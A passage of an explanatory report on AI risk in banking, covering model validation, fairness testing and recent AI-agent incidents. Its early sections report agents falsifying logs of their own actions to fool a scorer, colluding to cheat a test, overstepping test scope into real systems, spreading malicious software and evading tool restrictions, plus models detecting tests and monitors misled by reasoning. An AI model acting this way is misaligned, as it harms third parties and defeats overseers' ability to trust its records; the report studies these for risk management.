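The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to beat. A bank investigating a faulty model normally assumes the log is accurate, but here the systems under investigation had changed some of the logs. METR's figures are approximate because it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

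### Claude on the open internet

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic at first called these cases closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation.

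On 9 September Anthropic partly retracted that account, saying it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs because its only evidence for them was Claude's own statements. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers reran the model from points within the original transcript and edited the evidence it was given. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

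Anthropic blames what it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. The model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and it kept pursuing its task even when this could do harm. When the company tested its monitors on the case, it found that its live monitors would have caught the behaviour, but a set that relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed it, because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

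The UK AI Security Institute reported a different incident on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases that the company considers significantly less severe than the earlier incidents. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reported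 in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

The October cases may be more relevant to banks, because many banks will want an agent that looks things up and fills in forms, while few will ask one to carry out a cyberattack.

### How much of this was carelessness?

A sceptic can explain much of this without misalignment. People connected Anthropic's tests to the internet by mistake, switched the safeguards off and set tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI also missed warnings. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that someone had compromised the system the agents were using and took it offline, but the leaders responsible did not see the significance of the agents' messages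 to each other. Testing resumed on 7 July.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the sceptical view that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had stayed offline as intended. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Its search of about 481 million transcripts found four incidents of that severity, though most of them presumably gave Claude no opportunity to cause one. OpenAI describes its own agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the tests. Reward hacking was already on the 2016 list of things that could go wrong with an office cleaning robot.

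Carelessness gave the agents the chance to do damage, but it doesn't explain why they acted as they did. A scoring formula with the same accidental internet connection would have done nothing. The British testers provided internet access deliberately, and Mythos 5 still overstepped in about a fifth of the runs. Anthropic concluded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that alignment was to blame as well as security, and CyberScoop reported that OpenAI reached the same conclusion.

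The sceptic still seems right that none of these cases shows a model pursuing a goal of its own. The agents were mostly doing tasks people had given them, using means nobody had allowed. The Hugging Face case is less clear-cut, because some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. But even those experiments served a shared effort to cheat on the test.

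This kind of failure doesn't fit the bankers' categories very well either, because the harm did not come from a wrong estimate and the developers were using the models for the purpose they had chosen. Something similar might happen at the hypothetical bank if the agent had to clear a queue of complaints by midnight. It could mark them all as resolved and edit the customers' records to match, and the bank's dashboard would show that the queue had been cleared.

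### Treating a model as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed a way to prepare for such failures without first settling what causes them. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay of 10 October, recommends that companies treat advanced models like insider risks. In corporate security, an insider risk is the damage that someone could do with the access that comes with their job. Nadella does not assume that models are malicious. The argument is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an outsider's control, and companies have spent decades learning to limit what such people can do. Nadella suggests seven principles:

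- Companies should not depend on one model for an important outcome, or let it verify its own work.
- Every meaningful action should leave a readable record that nobody can tamper with.
- Companies should continuously test the whole system, including failures and attacks.
- They should decide for themselves what a model can access and do.
- Validation should be independent of the model under review.
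- Companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised and contain it, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.
- After a failure, companies should promptly tell those affected and share what went wrong.

Nadella explicitly sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", but someone who feared misalignment would choose much the same measures. A permission system that stops an agent from emptying an account by mistake will also stop it from doing so deliberately. That makes the proposal attractive to banks, which can adopt it without deciding whether models have goals of their own. Banks already use this method with their staff. A bank that forbids traders to confirm their own trades could also forbid its agent to approve credit limit increases that it proposed.

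Employees are an imperfect comparison, though. A clerk who considers fraud could lose a career or go to prison, and a bank's clerks rarely all go wrong in the same week, as about 700 of OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI also had isolation, monitoring and people who could have stopped the run, so external controls are not enough if agents can get through them or nobody acts on an alarm. But OpenAI says its product guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, which supports Nadella's case for putting such controls around every system. His advice suits Microsoft's business, because the company sells software for managing and securing AI, but it is mostly sensible.

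### From one bank to the whole system

Bank regulators have begun to worry about agents too. Some of the six unnamed people Anand and colleagues spoke to said that cyberattacks or rogue agents could undermine global financial stability. Three leading American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, are asking banks about their use of advanced AI. Their questions cover Chinese-developed technology, agents in cyber defence, and whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

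This is evidence of concern, and the article does not describe a rogue agent inside a bank. But the questions fit poorly with the American agencies' decision in April to leave agentic AI out of their model risk guidance. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but give only their own views, offer a theory of how agents could threaten the system. In their monograph, dated 22 August 2026, they first adapt the standard formula for expected credit losses to the harm one bank's agent might do, then consider a population of agents that run on the same underlying model.

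Suppose 1,000 banks each have an agent that goes badly wrong on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about ten banks are in trouble on a typical day, and the other 990 can absorb the shock. But suppose all the agents share a model, and a flaw in it makes them all fail on the same day. Then all 1,000 banks are in trouble at once on one day in 100, and none are on the other 99. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and each bank's model risk manager sees the same 1% failure rate, so even good validation at every bank might not reveal the difference.

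Reality probably lies somewhere in between, and textbook portfolio theory shows how much protection numbers can give. Let the loss from each agent have variance σ², a measure of how much it fluctuates, and let any two agents' losses have correlation ρ. The variance of the average loss across N agents is then:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. With a correlation of 0.2, going from ten agents to 1,000 reduces the variance from 28% of σ² to just over 20%, and adding more agents cannot reduce it below 20%. Nagaraj and Lee prove that expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, has a similar lower limit.

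They also study how failures spread. If each failing agent causes more than one other to fail on average, a local fault can cascade through the system. Separating groups of agents makes this less likely, but failures can also spread through messages when a compromised agent persuades others to misbehave. Agents that defer to each other more under stress can also fail together even if they run on different models, and buying from more suppliers does not prevent this.

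A shared model also attracts attackers, because the potential gain can grow with the number of banks that use it while the cost of the attack stays the same. Nagaraj and Lee expect banks to invest too little in prevention, since each bank that protects itself also protects others that don't pay for it. They see this as a case for regulation. They also conclude that dependence on any single model must be limited before trouble starts, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk.

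Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion about monitoring, that review cannot prevent irreversible harm, follows fairly directly from their assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. Banks can sometimes make an action reversible, for example by holding large payments for an hour before sending them. The monograph's numbers are illustrative and are not fitted to a real market, so it shows how a system-wide failure could happen but does not estimate how likely one is.

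Even so, the theory exposes a gap in Nadella's first principle. A bank could satisfy it by dividing important work between two models, but if every other bank chose the same two, a serious flaw in either would still reach all of them. A model risk manager can't tell from inside one bank which models the others use, but a supervisor can ask every bank. Reuters' sources say regulators think banks' dependence on outside technology providers needs more attention.

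## How does a bank validate a model?

A bank can at least examine its own models in detail by validating them, which means assessing whether each model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The hypothetical bank's credit-scoring formula is a good example to follow from start to finish, because it is the kind of ordinary statistical model that both the 2011 guidance and its 2026 replacement, SR 26-2, were meant for.

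### From proposal to retirement

Suppose the bank's card business wants a new scoring formula. The developers first write down its purpose, which is to rank new card applicants by how likely they are to default within a year. They use that purpose to choose which past loans to study. They fit the formula to some of those loans and test it on the others, including some from a later period.

The bank lists the formula in its model inventory. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested that each entry include the model's purpose, restrictions on its use, the source of its inputs, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the model should remain valid. In SR 26-2 the agencies ask only for enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together.

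The bank then rates the formula's materiality, which depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is SR 26-2's term for the bank's reliance on the output, and it can be measured in dollars, such as the $2 billion of card lending that the formula will influence. Assessing purpose takes judgment, but the agencies generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. This formula rates highly on both. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes that would make it material. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the 2011 guidance called materiality important but gave banks no framework for assessing it.

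Next, a validator reads the developers' documentation and reviews the formula's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense. Loans from city branches, for example, may be a poor guide to rural applicants. The validator also makes small changes to the inputs. If an extra $100 of annual income moves an applicant's estimated chance of default from 3% to 9%, something is probably wrong. Changing several inputs at once can reveal unexpected interactions. For machine-learning models with little theory to review, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies now accept that comparing them with other models may be more practical.

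Outcomes analysis compares the formula's estimates with what borrowers did. Suppose the formula predicts that 3% of 10,000 borrowers, or 300, will default, but 390 do. If defaults were independent, chance would usually keep the total within about 35 of the prediction, so the formula is too optimistic. But when the validator sorts the borrowers by score, those with worse scores did default more often, so the formula still ranks them well.

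The validator can therefore approve the formula with conditions. The card business may use it to rank applicants, but nobody may use it to forecast the bank's losses until the developers correct the level. In their 2011 guidance, the regulators told banks not to use a model with significant deficiencies, or to use it only under very tight constraints, and to reject it if the deficiencies were too severe to fix. SR 26-2 says more mildly that validation clarifies whether "corrective actions may be warranted". Both documents also allow early use with safeguards, as JPMorgan Chase does.

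Once the formula is running, the bank monitors it. Defaults take a year to appear, so analysts also track early signs such as a missed first payment. The 2011 guidance recommended studying overrides, which are cases where staff reject the model's output. If loan officers often accept applicants the formula would refuse, and those applicants repay, the formula is missing something the officers can see. The bank can then adjust the output by hand, refit the formula or build a new one.

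The biggest change in 2026 is to how often banks are expected to review and validate their models. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year and described full validation at a fixed interval as generally good practice. SR 26-2 sets no interval, so banks can keep their annual reviews, but examiners can no longer cite guidance that calls for them. The timing now depends on factors such as the model's purpose, how often it changes and what data the bank has.

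The agencies also shortened their treatment of independence. They removed detail on separate reporting lines, on pay tied to the quality of validation, and on validators' explicit authority to challenge developers, which affects how much power validators have in practice. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) calls it a notable shift that the quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This slightly overstates a real change, because the regulators had already written in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes.

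When the developers eventually build a replacement, they can run both formulas on the same loans to check that the new one predicts better, as the 2011 guidance advised after any adjustment to a model. The bank then retires the old formula. The 2011 guidance called for the model inventory to include recently retired models, while SR 26-2 mentions only models under development or in use. A bank still has good reason to keep the old entry, since a customer may ask years later why the bank turned her down.

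### Counting bad days

Validators get feedback much faster on a trading desk than on a loan book, because the desk makes or loses money every day. Banks estimate the desk's risk with value-at-risk models. Such a model might predict that the bank will lose more than $10 million on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss than that is called an exception. A correct model produces an average of 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, which is roughly a year.

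The standard test counts exceptions, which are days when the bank's trading loss exceeds the threshold set by its model. The test dates from *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996), a technical note from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. The committee's current rules, in *Internal models approach*, require two counts, one using the bank's actual profits and losses and the other using the result it would have had if it had held the previous evening's positions without trading. The higher count applies, and a day with missing figures counts as an exception.

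A correct model can have an unlucky year, so the validator needs to know how likely each count is. If exceptions are independent and each day has probability p of producing one, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is:

P(k) = [250! / (k! (250 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

If the model is correct, p is 1%, and the probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. If p is actually 2%, the bank exceeds its limit twice as often as the model predicts, and the same five probabilities are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, which add up to 43.9%.

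The Committee divides the possible numbers of exceptions into three zones. The middle zone, formerly called yellow, is now called amber. A bank's capital requirement depends partly on a multiplier that rises with the number of exceptions.

| Zone | Exceptions | Capital multiplier | Correct model (1%) | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
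| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A correct model falls outside the green zone about 11% of the time, and a model that understates the frequency of bad days by half stays inside it about 44% of the time. The test's power, meaning its chance of catching that faulty model, is therefore only about 56%. A green year is about twice as likely with the correct model as with the faulty one, so it is fairly weak evidence that the model is right.

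The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* concludes that no single cutoff keeps both errors low. If supervisors rejected a model only at seven or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject just 1.4% of correct models, but they would accept the 2% model 76% of the time. The guidance therefore includes an amber zone, where supervisors raise the capital requirement and ask the bank for more information before concluding that the model is wrong. In the red zone, they raise the requirement automatically or forbid the bank to use the model for this purpose.

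More data would make the test much more reliable. With 1,000 days and a cutoff of 15 exceptions, a correct model would fail about 8% of the time and the 2% model would pass about 10% of the time. But collecting that data takes four years, and the bank's positions and the markets will change in that time. The count also ignores the size and timing of the losses. Five exceptions in a year are only just enough for an amber result, but five in one week suggest that the model adapts too slowly to a crisis. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were therefore expected to look for clusters as well.

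### Four conditions for a useful test

Both examples rely on conditions that bankers seldom have to think about:

- The model has a stated use. The scoring formula was good enough to rank applicants and not good enough to forecast losses. Without a stated use, the validator could not have said whether it passed.
- Its output is repeatable. If the formula gave the same application a 3% chance of default on Monday and 9% on Tuesday, Monday's test would be a poor guide to Tuesday's decisions.
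- Outcomes arrive often enough. Even 250 a year are barely enough to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate. If a model estimates the loss that a bank should exceed once in 1,000 years, nobody can backtest it directly.
- The model does not react to being tested. A value-at-risk model calculates the same limit whether or not anyone is counting exceptions.

These are matters of degree. Even the scoring formula can't be fully checked against outcomes, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Repeatable answers also don't have to be identical, so a validator can test a model with some randomness by running it many times, as long as the overall pattern of answers is stable.

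### Where language models fall short

A bank can give a general-purpose language model a stated use by building a narrow product around it, such as an agent that only handles credit limits. This helps with validation, but customers can still type whatever they like.

Repeatability is harder to restore. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, a comment on Risk.net by an American model risk leader, says the discipline has relied on the assumption of "a stable and repeatable output" for more than two decades. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested that assumption on financial tasks. They ran five language models 16 times under each set of conditions, with temperature set to zero so that a model always chooses the likeliest next fragment of text. Two small models gave identical answers every time. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, was consistent in only 12.5% of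 runs, although with so few runs the true figure could plausibly be between 3.5% and 36%.

A model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, because a server processes requests in batches and the batch size can slightly change the arithmetic. The variation also depended on the task. With a little randomness added, database queries stayed the same while answers drawn from company filings varied.

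The experiment shows that a bank has to measure repeatability for its own model and task rather than assume it. But Khatchadourian and Franco go too far in concluding that the largest model is unsuitable for regulated work. Neither version of the American guidance requires identical wording, and a model can be consistent and still wrong. Khatchadourian and Franco also work for IBM, which makes one of the two small models that did best.

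When a model's answers vary, a change in the decision matters more than a change in the wording. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, described a borrower with an income of €60,000, annual debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. They gave a small Gemini model explicit rules under which this borrower is a medium risk, because the debt payments are 40% of income. They asked for the risk category in five ways, 100 times each at three temperatures. Some answers were "high", and the number of these depended strongly on how the question was worded. Telling the model to review the ratio did not fix the problem. All three temperatures were well above zero, so a bank that chose a lower one might see less variation.

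Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose validating the whole distribution of answers. Suppose one wording wrongly produces "high" in 8 runs out of 100 and another in 20. If each wrong answer costs the bank €50 in lost business, the expected cost per application is €4 with the first wording and €10 with the second. The validator can make the same comparison before and after adding a safeguard. Someone still has to decide what counts as an answer. In some runs the model wrote "High risk" and then corrected itself a few lines later. They counted these as errors, but the wording used in those runs would have scored 100% if they had counted the final answer.

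Validators also have fewer outcomes to check an agent against. The bank eventually learns whether a customer defaults after the agent raises her credit limit, but somebody has to listen to her phone call to find out whether the agent summarised it accurately. Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a validator runs n independent trials and sees no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. For 100 trials, that is about 3%, or 300 failures in 10,000 requests.

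Language models can also often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to 12 models and asked them which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors.

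This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. The model may not do so unprompted, or may behave the same even if it does. But the validator can no longer assume that the model will behave the same in testing as in use. A bank could make its tests harder to recognise by building them from its own customers' messages, with names and account details removed.

### Adapting the tests to generated text

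SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but a group at Wells Fargo had already tried to fit it into the older guidance. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual stages and changes the tests within them. It is written for systems that summarise customer calls or answer questions from a bank's policy documents.

The bank still starts with a risk rating, which now also depends on whether the bank can put the necessary controls in place. The review of conceptual soundness covers the choice of language model, the quality of the data, the instructions and settings, how far anyone can explain the output, fairness, and a comparison with alternatives. For example, if software that copies the key sentences from a call works nearly as well as a language model that writes a summary, the bank may not need the language model. The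 group acknowledges that nobody has a satisfactory method for explaining the model as a whole.

Outcomes analysis has five parts:

- Validators measure performance and try to reproduce the output. If they can't reproduce it exactly, they measure how much its meaning varies between runs.
- They check robustness by adding misspellings, swapping in synonyms or reordering the source documents, none of which should change the substance of the answer.
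- They group inputs by meaning and look for groups on which the system does badly, such as complaints about foreign transactions.
- They look for hallucinations, meaning false statements that sound plausible.
- They look for toxic language, usually with another model trained to spot it.

One way to catch a hallucination automatically is to have a second model judge whether each statement contradicts the source. Another is to generate the answer several times and look for disagreements, on the theory that invented facts will vary. This misses an error the model makes every time. A third is to turn the key facts in an answer into questions, have a model answer them separately, and compare the results.

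These methods use another model's ratings in place of missing outcomes, so people have to check a sample. Suppose the automatic judge passes 9,500 of 10,000 call summaries, and staff reread 200 of the passed summaries and find errors in ten. At that 5% rate, about 475 of the passed summaries are probably faulty. Adding the 500 that the judge failed gives about 975 faulty summaries, and a bank that relied on the judge alone would have found only about half of them.

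Bhattacharyya and colleagues also propose controls on use. The bank can restrict the system to its approved task, so that it has a stated use again, and have trained staff review every output before anyone relies on it. The hypothetical bank's agent would break the review rule, because it changes credit limits without anyone checking. The framework is sensible for systems that write drafts for people, but it includes no experimental results and no test for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being validated.

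### Using AI to validate models

Banks could also give language models some of the validators' own work, such as reading a developer's documents and drafting findings. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, argues that comparing such an agent with the current manual process overstates the agent's contribution. A bank that introduces an agent usually also has to digitise its records and automate its routine checks, and those improvements would catch many faults without a language model.

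The proposed remedy is to build the automated workflow first, measure what it finds, and then add an agent for a single task. Only faults that the workflow missed count in the agent's favor. The agent cannot waive a test or approve a model.

Ahmadi Achachlouei tried these scoring rules on six versions of an artificial credit scorecard, with five planted faults in total. In one version, a wrong weight raised a risky applicant's score from 536 to 561, above the cutoff of 550. The automated workflow caught this fault and two others. It failed to flag a developer's claim that the predictions were acceptable, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults where the model predicted 20. It also missed a gap in the evidence about how one input affects different groups of applicants.

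No AI agent took part. Instead, five scripted reviewers played out known kinds of good and bad behaviour:

| Scripted reviewer | All faults found | Faults found beyond the workflow | Other mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats the workflow's report | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Escalates everything | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Flags harmless differences | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms out of 14 possible |
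| Believes the developer | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorses all 3 false statements |

A simple count of faults gives the four bad reviewers the same score, and all of their successes came from the workflow, but the new rules distinguish between them. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added an automatic check for the group with too many defaults, the reviewer that only repeats the workflow's report had not changed, yet its count rose from three faults to four. An agent's apparent value therefore depends heavily on how good the bank's ordinary checks already are, and a bank with poor checks could easily pay for an agent when it needed a better script.

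Validators also need to check their tools. An early version of the test suite passed all 41 of its checks even though the part meant to compare two versions of the scorecard never ran the version under test.

Cost is another hurdle. In one example, an agent costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per validation, and staff time costs $150 an hour. To break even, the agent must save 14 hours of staff time per validation if the bank uses it for 50 validations, or 67 hours if the bank uses it for only ten. Those savings are what remains after subtracting the time people spend checking and correcting the agent.

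All of this tests the scoring rules, but it doesn't show whether a real agent would find anything that the workflow misses. Ahmadi Achachlouei plans a pilot with 12 independently written sets of cases and two validators who won't know which outputs came from the agent. Even if the agent made no serious mistake in any of the 12 sets, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 299 sets without a serious mistake.

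## How does a responsible-AI team review a product?

Responsible-AI reviewers start with the people a product affects, because a credit-scoring formula can pass every test a validator runs and still produce results that many customers would call unfair. Microsoft and Google both publish their review processes in some detail, and Google's latest account is *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Microsoft designed its process for software rather than lending, so the hypothetical bank's agent better illustrates the fairness tests.

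### Intake and impact assessment

A product team at Microsoft begins by answering a few factual questions about what it wants to release. An automated system uses the answers to set a risk level and send the team a list of requirements. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft received nearly 2,500 generative AI cases and reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses. Nearly 30% of the sensitive uses were systems built for particular customers, and 10% of those systems, or about 13, were for financial services.

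The bank's position is most like Microsoft's when Microsoft deploys another company's AI application. Microsoft staff first check whether the use falls into a restricted category, and they cannot proceed if it does. They then consider the intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, and add safeguards. Finally, they document the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead, and record the system in an internal registry much like a bank's model inventory.

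In an impact assessment, the bank's team would list everyone the agent affects, including customers who ask for a higher limit, customers whose limits the agent cuts without a request, and relatives who depend on the same card. For each group, the team would write down what could go wrong and what the bank will do about it.

The exercise can change a product. When Microsoft reviewed Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions, the team realised that people often leave out important details, such as a recent long flight when they ask about calf pain. So the team designed the service to ask follow-up questions. A customer who asks the bank for a higher limit may likewise not mention that she is about to lose her job.

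### Comparing approval rates

Suppose 1,000 customers from each of two groups ask the agent for a higher limit, and it approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.70. Since 1978, American agencies have treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring. Analysts have borrowed this rule of thumb for lending.

A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the agent treats the groups differently. If only 50 customers in each group had asked, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time even if the agent treated both groups alike. The rule can also miss large disparities when approvals are common. If the agent approved 98% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio would be 0.92, which easily passes, but the agent would refuse customers in group B five times as often.

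The team also needs to know who belongs to which group. American lenders generally may not ask card applicants about their race, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Mistakes in these estimates make the groups' approval rates look more alike. If analysts put one customer in five in the wrong group, they measure approval rates of 56.4% and 45.6% instead of 60% and 42%. The ratio rises to 0.81, so the agent passes.

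The European Union has tried to make this easier with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lets deployers as well as developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias.

### Two fairness standards that conflict

Group B's lower approval rate could come from a biased formula, or from a real difference in how many customers would keep up their payments. Suppose the team somehow knew who would pay on time at the higher limit:

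| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers who ask | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would pay on time | 900 | 600 |
| Approved among those who would pay on time | 594 (66%) | 396 (66%) |
| Would miss payments | 100 | 400 |
| Approved among those who would miss payments | 6 (6%) | 24 (6%) |
| All approvals | 600 (60%) | 420 (42%) |

The agent fails the four-fifths rule even though it makes errors at the same rate in both groups. In each group, it refuses 34% of the customers who would pay on time and approves 6% of those who would not.

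This is not a quirk of the numbers. Let *r* be the share of a group that would pay on time, *t* the share of those customers that the agent approves, and *f* the share of the other customers that it approves. The group's approval rate is then:

*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their approval rates is:

(*r*A − *r*B)(*t* − *f*)

In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which is the whole gap. It is zero only if both groups would pay on time equally often or if *t* equals *f*, which would mean the agent is no more likely to approve a reliable customer than an unreliable one.

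The bank could equalise approvals by accepting another 180 customers from group B. Even if all of them would pay on time, the bank would then refuse 4% of the reliable customers in group B and 34% of those in group A. In practice, some of the 180 would miss payments and end up with debts they could not manage.

Another common standard is that approved customers should be equally likely to miss payments, whichever group they belong to. The agent fails this one too, because 1% of the approved customers in group A would miss payments, compared with nearly 6% in group B. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Alexandra Chouldechova proved that standards like these can't all be met unless the groups have equal repayment rates or the predictions are perfect.

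So the team has to choose a standard, and it can't settle the choice by calculation. A supporter of equal approval rates would argue that group B may miss more payments because of low pay or past discrimination, and that a bank that takes this difference as given helps perpetuate it. A supporter of equal error rates would answer that approving people who can't repay doesn't help them. The second argument seems stronger for credit limits, but equal error rates are harder to check when the bank doesn't know whether the customers it refused would have repaid.

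Calculations can still help the team find a better formula. Suppose a version without one of the inputs approves 58% of group A and 49% of group B, and adds $50,000 a year to expected losses. The ratio rises to 0.84, and the bank can decide whether that increase is worth $50,000 a year.

### Testing what the agent reads and writes

An agent can also treat people unfairly because of how they write. To test for this, the team could write each of 500 requests twice, once in fluent English and once with a learner's mistakes, with identical account details. If the agent decides differently in 60 pairs and favours the fluent version in 50 of those 60, chance is not a plausible explanation. The team can run this test without knowing any customer's race or how likely they are to repay.

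To check privacy, testers can create fictional customers with distinctive details and try to get the agent to reveal those details to someone else. It would be safer for the bank to make such leaks impossible by restricting the agent's lookup tool to the logged-in customer's account. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that sends emails and manages calendars, is similarly restricted to data that its user already has permission to see.

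Copilot Cowork went through a sensitive-use review because it is an agent. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified several main risks, including harmful output, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The developers tested for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork must now get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original request gave permission. Microsoft says the results showed "a higher degree of resistance", but its account of the review gives no figures or baseline. The account also doesn't describe any comparison between groups of people, presumably because Cowork doesn't make lending decisions.

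Red-teaming also involves trade-offs. Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1 without safety filters, then with them, and then against internal and public sets of difficult prompts. In a final check on child safety, testers found that the model sometimes added children to pictures when nobody had asked for them. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block more harmless pictures. The bank would face a similar choice with a filter for abusive messages, which might also block an angry customer's legitimate complaint.

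The scores also call for some caution, because Microsoft's own researchers found significant problems with common red-teaming metrics and with tests in which one model judges another's output.

### Documentation and complaints

Developers publish much of what they learn in a model card, a short document on what a model is for, how they tested it and where it tends to fail. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 and wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups of people. Microsoft now also writes cards for applications and platforms, and has published 20 of them since January 2026. These newer cards set out what Microsoft does and what its customers should do. That is useful because, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, it is often unclear whether a system's developer or its buyer should be accountable for it.

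A customer whose credit limit has been cut by the agent wants to know why and how to get the decision changed. American lenders must generally give specific reasons when they refuse a requested increase or cut an individual customer's limit. The bank should therefore record the factors that determined the decision when the agent makes it. If the bank asks the language model for a reason afterwards, it may get a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the decision.

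Microsoft's Security Response Center received more than 11,000 reports in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 28% of these cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13% as harm derived from AI. Reporting to the center suits a researcher who has found a new attack, but the bank's customer needs someone who can look at her account and restore her limit. The bank could also compare how often appeals succeed in each group, which might reveal mistakes that its earlier tests missed.

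### What American law now requires

Until July 2026, an American card lender with a ratio of 0.70 could face legal trouble. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included an "effects test" for what lawyers call disparate impact. Under this test, a practice that hurt a protected group more than others could break the law even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless the lender could justify it.

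The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed the test. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but, unlike the Fair Housing Act, has no wording about effects. It also worries that, to avoid liability, lenders would consider race when designing their policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Many critics pointed to the law's history, which includes a 1976 Senate report saying that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Many also argued that the test matters more as lenders adopt AI.

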